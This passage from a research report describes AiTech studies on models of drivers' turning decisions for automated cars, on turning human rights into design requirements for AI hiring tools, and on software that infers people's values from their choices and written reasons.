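In the second experiment, drivers with more time did not generally take longer to go, except when the car braked for two seconds. The results therefore gave little reason to include a falling threshold, which had been treated as essential in the first experiment. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The first experiment used longer distances, which may have changed how much time pressure drivers felt. It also had no measure of how long drivers took to decide to *stay*, so its data constrained the model less tightly.

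The new measure also had a weakness, because drivers pressed the accelerator to go but had to press a button on the steering wheel to show that they were staying. The 2022 paper had avoided such a button because it is less automatic than a pedal and could make decisions to stay look slower. The evidence for an initial bias rests largely on fast "go" and slow "stay" responses, so the button could explain part of it. The navigation system had also told drivers to turn left, which may have made going the default.

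In *Knowing When to Move*, a master's thesis supervised by Zgonnikov, Van Waveren (2026) modelled drivers' decisions on a road too narrow for two cars to pass, where neither car had priority. The data came from another team's experiment, in which 36 people in a laboratory and 175 online watched three-second videos and pressed a key to drive on or wait. The best-fitting models started almost exactly midway between the thresholds, which also suggests that the strong bias towards going may be specific to the left-turn experiment. Models with fixed thresholds reproduced the choices well but underestimated the slower response times.

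Results on the thresholds remain mixed. In *Are you sure?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) asked 17 drivers how confident they were after each left turn. Response times again rose with time-to-arrival, and the researchers again used falling thresholds, but they did not compare them with fixed ones. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) made that comparison with 30 drivers who had to decide whether to overtake a slow car. A model with fixed thresholds and a bias that depended on the driver's own speed reproduced all ten patterns the researchers looked for, while the same model with falling thresholds reproduced seven.

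*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review with the same title as the thesis, found this disagreement across the field. It covered 28 publications, 23 of them written or co-written by at least one of the reviewers. Falling thresholds improved the fit in some studies but not in others, and models of this family did not consistently outperform other kinds. Urgency seems to matter in some traffic situations and not others, but nobody can yet predict which.

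### What a car could do with such a model

An automated car could use a model like this to test a manoeuvre before making it. The model takes a planned sequence of speeds and predicts how likely a waiting driver is to turn and how long the decision will take. Zgonnikov and colleagues simulated many combinations of braking strength and duration that they had not tested on people. According to their 2024 paper, developers hardly ever check the models of human behaviour in existing planning software against the behaviour they are supposed to predict. The paper presents such research as a way to give machines appropriate representations of people, and cites AiTech's joint paper on why that matters.

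The simulations also exposed a flaw in the model, which stops at its first decision and cannot revise it. As a result, about 2% of simulated drivers stayed where they were even when the car slowed from 15 to 2.5 m/s. Real drivers probably keep watching after they decide. A model that kept adding evidence for a second after the decision best explained the confidence of drivers in Bontje and Zgonnikov's study.

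A carmaker would need much more evidence before relying on any of this. The researchers recruited the 19 drivers in the braking experiment on a university campus. They were aged 22 to 28, and 16 were men. Data from thousands of turns describe those 19 people precisely, but can't show how a nervous learner or a 75-year-old would react, or how anyone would behave on a real road, where a mistake could be fatal. The researchers fitted the second model to everyone's data together, as if to one average driver, and did not test it on new people. Bontje and colleagues found the same practices in most of the publications they reviewed that estimated a model's parameters. A signal that works at one junction also may not work elsewhere. In the overtaking study, the oncoming car was at least 240 metres away and brief braking had no detectable effect, perhaps because drivers could not see it on the simulator's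 screen.

The models also leave out the person who worried Beckers and colleagues most, the supervisor inside the automated car. They predict what another driver will do, but this meets only part of property 2, under which representations should also include people's moral reasons. Brief braking shows why prediction alone is not enough. By the writer's own calculation, once the car in the worked example is back at its original speed, it is only four metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The other driver has gained less than a quarter of a second, yet is more likely to pull out. The experiment recorded choices, timing and complaints, but did not assess whether the extra turns were safe. Zgonnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the manoeuvre is ambiguous, because the car seems to give way and then takes priority. They make no recommendation on whether real cars should use it.

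## Human values and rights in hiring and other decisions

The driver models leave out people's moral reasons. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to those reasons, so somebody has to find out what they are. Two AiTech members, Aizenberg and Van den Hoven, proposed asking the people a system affects and turning their answers into design requirements. Another member, Cavalcante Siebert, studied whether software could work out a person's values from what they do.

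### From a right to a design requirement

In the AiTech paper *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020), Aizenberg and van den Hoven criticised engineers for trying to solve problems such as discrimination mathematically, without studying the setting. They also argued that people who called for ethical AI rarely explained how to proceed beyond stressing transparency and fairness. Their alternative is Design for Values, an approach that turns moral values into concrete requirements, with the people affected taking part.

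The starting values are dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity, taken from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Dignity is at the top, and the other three values and the right to life serve it. To make dignity less abstract, Aizenberg and van den Hoven list three ways of violating it, taken from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal: humiliating people, treating them merely as a means, and rejecting what they have to offer. Humiliation includes taking away people's control over how they present themselves to others, which became the main theme of Aizenberg's work on hiring. Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat rights as moral values, not as case law, so the resulting requirements can go further than the law. They accept that other societies may start from other values.

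The method then works down a values hierarchy, the kind of chart that the joint paper later recommended for documenting decisions. The hierarchy runs from values to *norms*, which are the properties a system should have in a particular setting, and then to requirements. Privacy, for example, might mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erase one's data. Consent then becomes an explicit opt-in, and confidentiality becomes a form of encryption that lets software compute on data without decrypting it. These steps are not deductions, since privacy may mean something else in another setting, and participants have to explain how each item serves the one above it.

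Designers identify the people affected and the values at stake, study those people's views through interviews, surveys, imagined scenarios and prototypes, and build and test possible solutions. They repeat these steps because a prototype may reveal an unnoticed conflict. They should also pay attention when a participant falls silent, because others may have shut that person out. If no design satisfies the norms, the hierarchy shows which right would be compromised, and it may be best not to use AI at all.

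That decision depends partly on what a human activity is for. Aizenberg and van den Hoven borrow an example from earlier work on care robots by Santoni de Sio and Aimee van Wynsberghe. A robot might lift a patient out of bed safely, but a nurse who does the lifting also builds a relationship that later helps the patient be honest about symptoms. Robots and healthcare otherwise hardly appear in AiTech's news from 2019 to 2022, where TU Delft listed an interview with Abbink about designing robots that interact with people, but no healthcare project.

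### A video interview without explanations

The joint paper's hiring scenario is a good case for trying out the method. Applicants record answers to an employer's questions, and software uses their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to score traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who go through to the next round. The employer wants to save money and hopes the software will discriminate less than people do.

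Neither paper draws a full values hierarchy for this employer, but part of one might look like this:

| Value | Possible norm | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Applicants can correct a misreading of their answers | Applicants see how the software interpreted them and can reply before anyone decides |
| Equality | Scores depend only on what the job needs | Developers leave out faces and voices unless they can show a link to performance in the job |
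| Solidarity | Illness or unemployment does not count against applicants without a hearing | A recruiter reads what applicants write about such circumstances |

The method involves real applicants and employers because they might reject any of these entries. Two of the three requirements need changes to the employer's procedures as well as to the software.

In the scenario, applicants see neither their score nor an explanation. Someone who fails cannot tell whether the software misread an answer, marked down an accent or correctly detected a lack of experience, and so has nothing specific to contest. The employer gets no explanation either, so it could not defend the decision. Aizenberg and van den Hoven want whoever operates the system to bear the burden of proof. Existing law can require less. New York City requires bias audits and notice to candidates for some hiring tools, according to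 *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), but these do not in themselves let anyone correct a misreading.

Showing people the score would not be enough, because if they cannot dispute it, they may simply learn to behave in whatever way earns a high one. Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse (2026) report such an effect in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, based on research with more than 13,000 participants. Candidates who believed an algorithm was judging them emphasised their analytical strengths and played down empathy and creativity.

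The word "competence" causes a different problem, because the way the developers trained the software makes "competent" effectively mean similar to the employees managers already rate highly. An applicant may understand the word differently, and nothing in the process would reveal this. This meaning also works against the employer's wish for a more diverse staff. Van der Ploeg's Delft master's thesis, *The Meaning in Hiring* (2021), describes a similar problem with a recruitment tool that Amazon began building in 2014. The tool favoured words that men used more often in their CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", and Amazon disbanded the team in 2017. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest explanations that link what an applicant did in the interview to what competence means in that job, so that any disagreement becomes visible.

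The software has already removed everyone below the pass mark, so even a careful manager who works only from the resulting list can remove names but cannot reinstate a good applicant. To do that, the manager would need time to watch some of the rejected applicants' interviews and permission to overrule the score.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which a firm randomly assigned applications to human or AI interviewers. In the main comparison, which covered 53,660 applications, AI interviewers led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. This is good evidence against a blanket objection to AI interviewers. But human recruiters still evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire, so the experiment did not test the automatic scoring and rejection that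 make the joint paper's scenario troubling.

### Control over how employers see an applicant

Aizenberg returned to the subject with Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven (2023), in *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments*. The link to AiTech here is through the authors. The paper is a conceptual analysis that draws on several decades of writing about psychological testing, and it contains no experiment. It argues that AI hiring tools inherit four assumptions from traditional tests:

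- a person's attribute is stable over time and across settings;
- it has a true value;
- differences between measurements are errors;
- a number can represent it meaningfully.

These assumptions are reasonable for the ability to lift a certain weight but not, according to Aizenberg and colleagues, for teamwork or creativity, because people express these differently in different settings and work out with others what they mean. The researchers give the example of Paul, an applicant whose team covered for sick colleagues during the pandemic. Face to face, he can tell the employer, Michelle, why this matters to him and correct her if she misunderstands. An AI interview turns his story into a teamwork score, and if the score is low, Michelle will probably never hear the story. The researchers conclude that such tools are unsuited to assessing these attributes and that using them anyway infringes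 applicants' dignity.

This argument is strong against a vendor who claims to have measured teamwork, but weaker against one who claims only that the score predicts who will do well, since a crude number can be a useful predictor without capturing what anybody means by teamwork. Such a vendor would still need evidence, and the paper cites an audit of two personality-assessment tools that found neither reliable enough. Testers themselves use reliability as a standard, so the audit counts against those two tools even if one rejects the philosophical argument.

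Van der Ploeg, who thanks Aizenberg for his help, explored the problem with seven students and recent graduates. They recorded answers for what looked like an AI interviewer. It gave them too little time, for example, or claimed not to have received an answer. Afterwards each participant got a deliberately bad report, with an unexplained percentage and garbled quotations. In one, the name of the Dutch research organisation TNO became "They know". Five of the seven found it hard to express what they meant, and a common complaint was that they could not ask questions in return.

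The interview deliberately exaggerated the faults of real products, so the results do not show how common those faults are. The most useful finding is that many participants tried to make sense of the report, and one partly recognised herself in it, although van der Ploeg had designed it to be nonsense. An explanation can therefore convince an applicant even when it is wrong, which supports another of the thesis's recommendations, that applicants should be able to escalate a problem.

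For the graduation project *Empowering Academic Graduate Job Search* (2020), Ter Haar Romenij designed a platform on which graduates search for vacancies by the tasks they would like to do, so that they and employers describe work in the same terms. Job seekers helped to develop the vocabulary for three Delft master's programmes. TU Delft's *Empowering job seekers with effective self-representation* presents the project, which Aizenberg and Giaccardi helped to supervise, as a practical example of AiTech's human-rights approach. The final product was an interface design, so it is not yet known whether the platform would lead to better matches.

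This kind of participation is slow, and the participants may never agree. Aizenberg and van den Hoven answer that a hierarchy at least makes disagreements specific, because people can argue about one norm or requirement rather than privacy in general. They leave open who should choose the participants, how to judge whether there is consensus, and when to stop. According to the 2023 paper, employers would have to spend more time and money, especially on jobs that attract many applicants, but any loss of applicants' control needs a strong justification.

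Neither answer settles who should prevail when applicants and the employer want different things, and the employer buys the system. Van der Ploeg suspected that people applying for high-volume jobs have the least chance to represent themselves, because the employer can easily find someone else. The thesis included few such people, as its participants were mostly well educated and looking for work in design.

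### Inferring values from behaviour

Software that could infer people's values by watching them would avoid much of this effort. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tested the idea with AiTech's support. They used the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer demands a share of a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The players were simulated, and the sum was 1,000.

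Each simulated proposer chose a demand according to a simple rule:

demand = w × V + (1 − w) × N

V is the demand that suits the proposer's own balance between wealth and fairness. N is the social norm, which the proposer places halfway between the lowest demand that responders have rejected and the highest they have accepted. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the proposer's own values count relative to the norm. A second program, the profiler, had to use the demands to infer w and the proposer's balance between wealth and fairness.

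An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose responders have rejected a demand of 700 and accepted one of 500, so that N is 600, and the proposer now demands 650. At least three kinds of proposer would do that:

| V | w | Demand now (N = 600) | Next demand if the responder rejects 650 (N = 575) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 1 | 650 | 650 |
| 700 | 0.5 | 650 | about 638 |
| 800 | 0.25 | 650 | about 631 |

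The proposer in the top row wants only a little more than half and ignores the norm. The one in the bottom row is much greedier but mostly does what others seem to expect. The profiler can tell them apart only once the norm changes.

In 100 simulated games, the profiler tried 19,392 combinations of settings for each estimate and kept those that best fitted the demands. After one to four rounds, an average of 69.2 combinations fitted equally well. After ten rounds, a single combination fitted best in 57.4% of cases. The researchers then let the profiler gather more information in one of two ways. It could play as the responder, accepting or rejecting demands to widen the range of norms it observed, or ask the proposer a "what if" question about an earlier round, such as what the next demand would have been after a rejection instead of an acceptance.

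| Method, after ten rounds | Single best answer | Average extra interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 57.4% | none |
| Playing as responder | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| "What if" questions | 83.5% | 1.8 |

The questions were therefore far more efficient, although Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that people could easily remember and reimagine an earlier round. A single best answer may also be wrong. The researchers measured how many answers remained and how well they reproduced the demands, but not how close they came to the proposers' true settings, even though they knew these.

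The simulation's evidence that values are hard to infer applies to real people better than its success rates do. The profiler was given the exact rule behind every demand and had to find only two numbers, yet it often could not settle on one answer. People have more than two values, change their minds and follow no known formula, so their values should generally be harder to infer. The researchers had tuned the simulation to 5,950 human demands and replies from earlier experiments. Its average demand was close to the human average in the first round (558 against 562) but higher by the tenth (647 against 584).

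### Adding people's reasons

Cavalcante Siebert, who also publishes as Siebert, later worked on a remedy, which was to consider people's reasons as well as their choices. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) analysed a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice in writing. For each person, the researchers tried to rank five values, including cost-effectiveness, cooperation and care for the landscape. The article appeared in a journal in 2025, and its link to AiTech is Cavalcante Siebert's authorship.

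The method that used only people's choices worked badly because it credited a policy's points to every value that people commonly associated with that policy. People associated cost-effectiveness with all six policies, so it ranked first or joint first for everyone, however they had divided their points. The combined method adjusted these links for each person. For example, if someone supported a policy for the sake of cooperation and did not mention cost-effectiveness, the method could stop crediting that policy's points to cost-effectiveness.

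Two evaluators read survey participants' choices and written reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made. In those cases, a method that used both choices and reasons matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as one that used choices alone. A method that used only the reasons did almost as well as the combined one, so the choices added little. Nobody asked the participants whether the value rankings were right.

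A 2022 conference paper had already compared these methods. The later article added a rule for deciding whose reasons to check first, so that a language model would learn to recognise values with fewer questions. The rule selected people whose choices implied a ranking of values most different from the one their reasons implied. In a test on the stored survey answers, it did no better than selecting people at random. It tended to pick people who had written very little, because their reasons left most of the values tied.

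Cavalcante Siebert and his co-authors reply to the objection that behaviour is ambiguous by saying that software should interact with people and ask them questions. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the effort of participation. Liscio and colleagues worry that the extra work may put people off, and they suggest letting participants correct the estimates themselves. They also say that their method describes the values people hold and does not prescribe what people should do. The distinction matters in hiring because software that correctly inferred an employer's values from past decisions would also learn the employer's prejudices.
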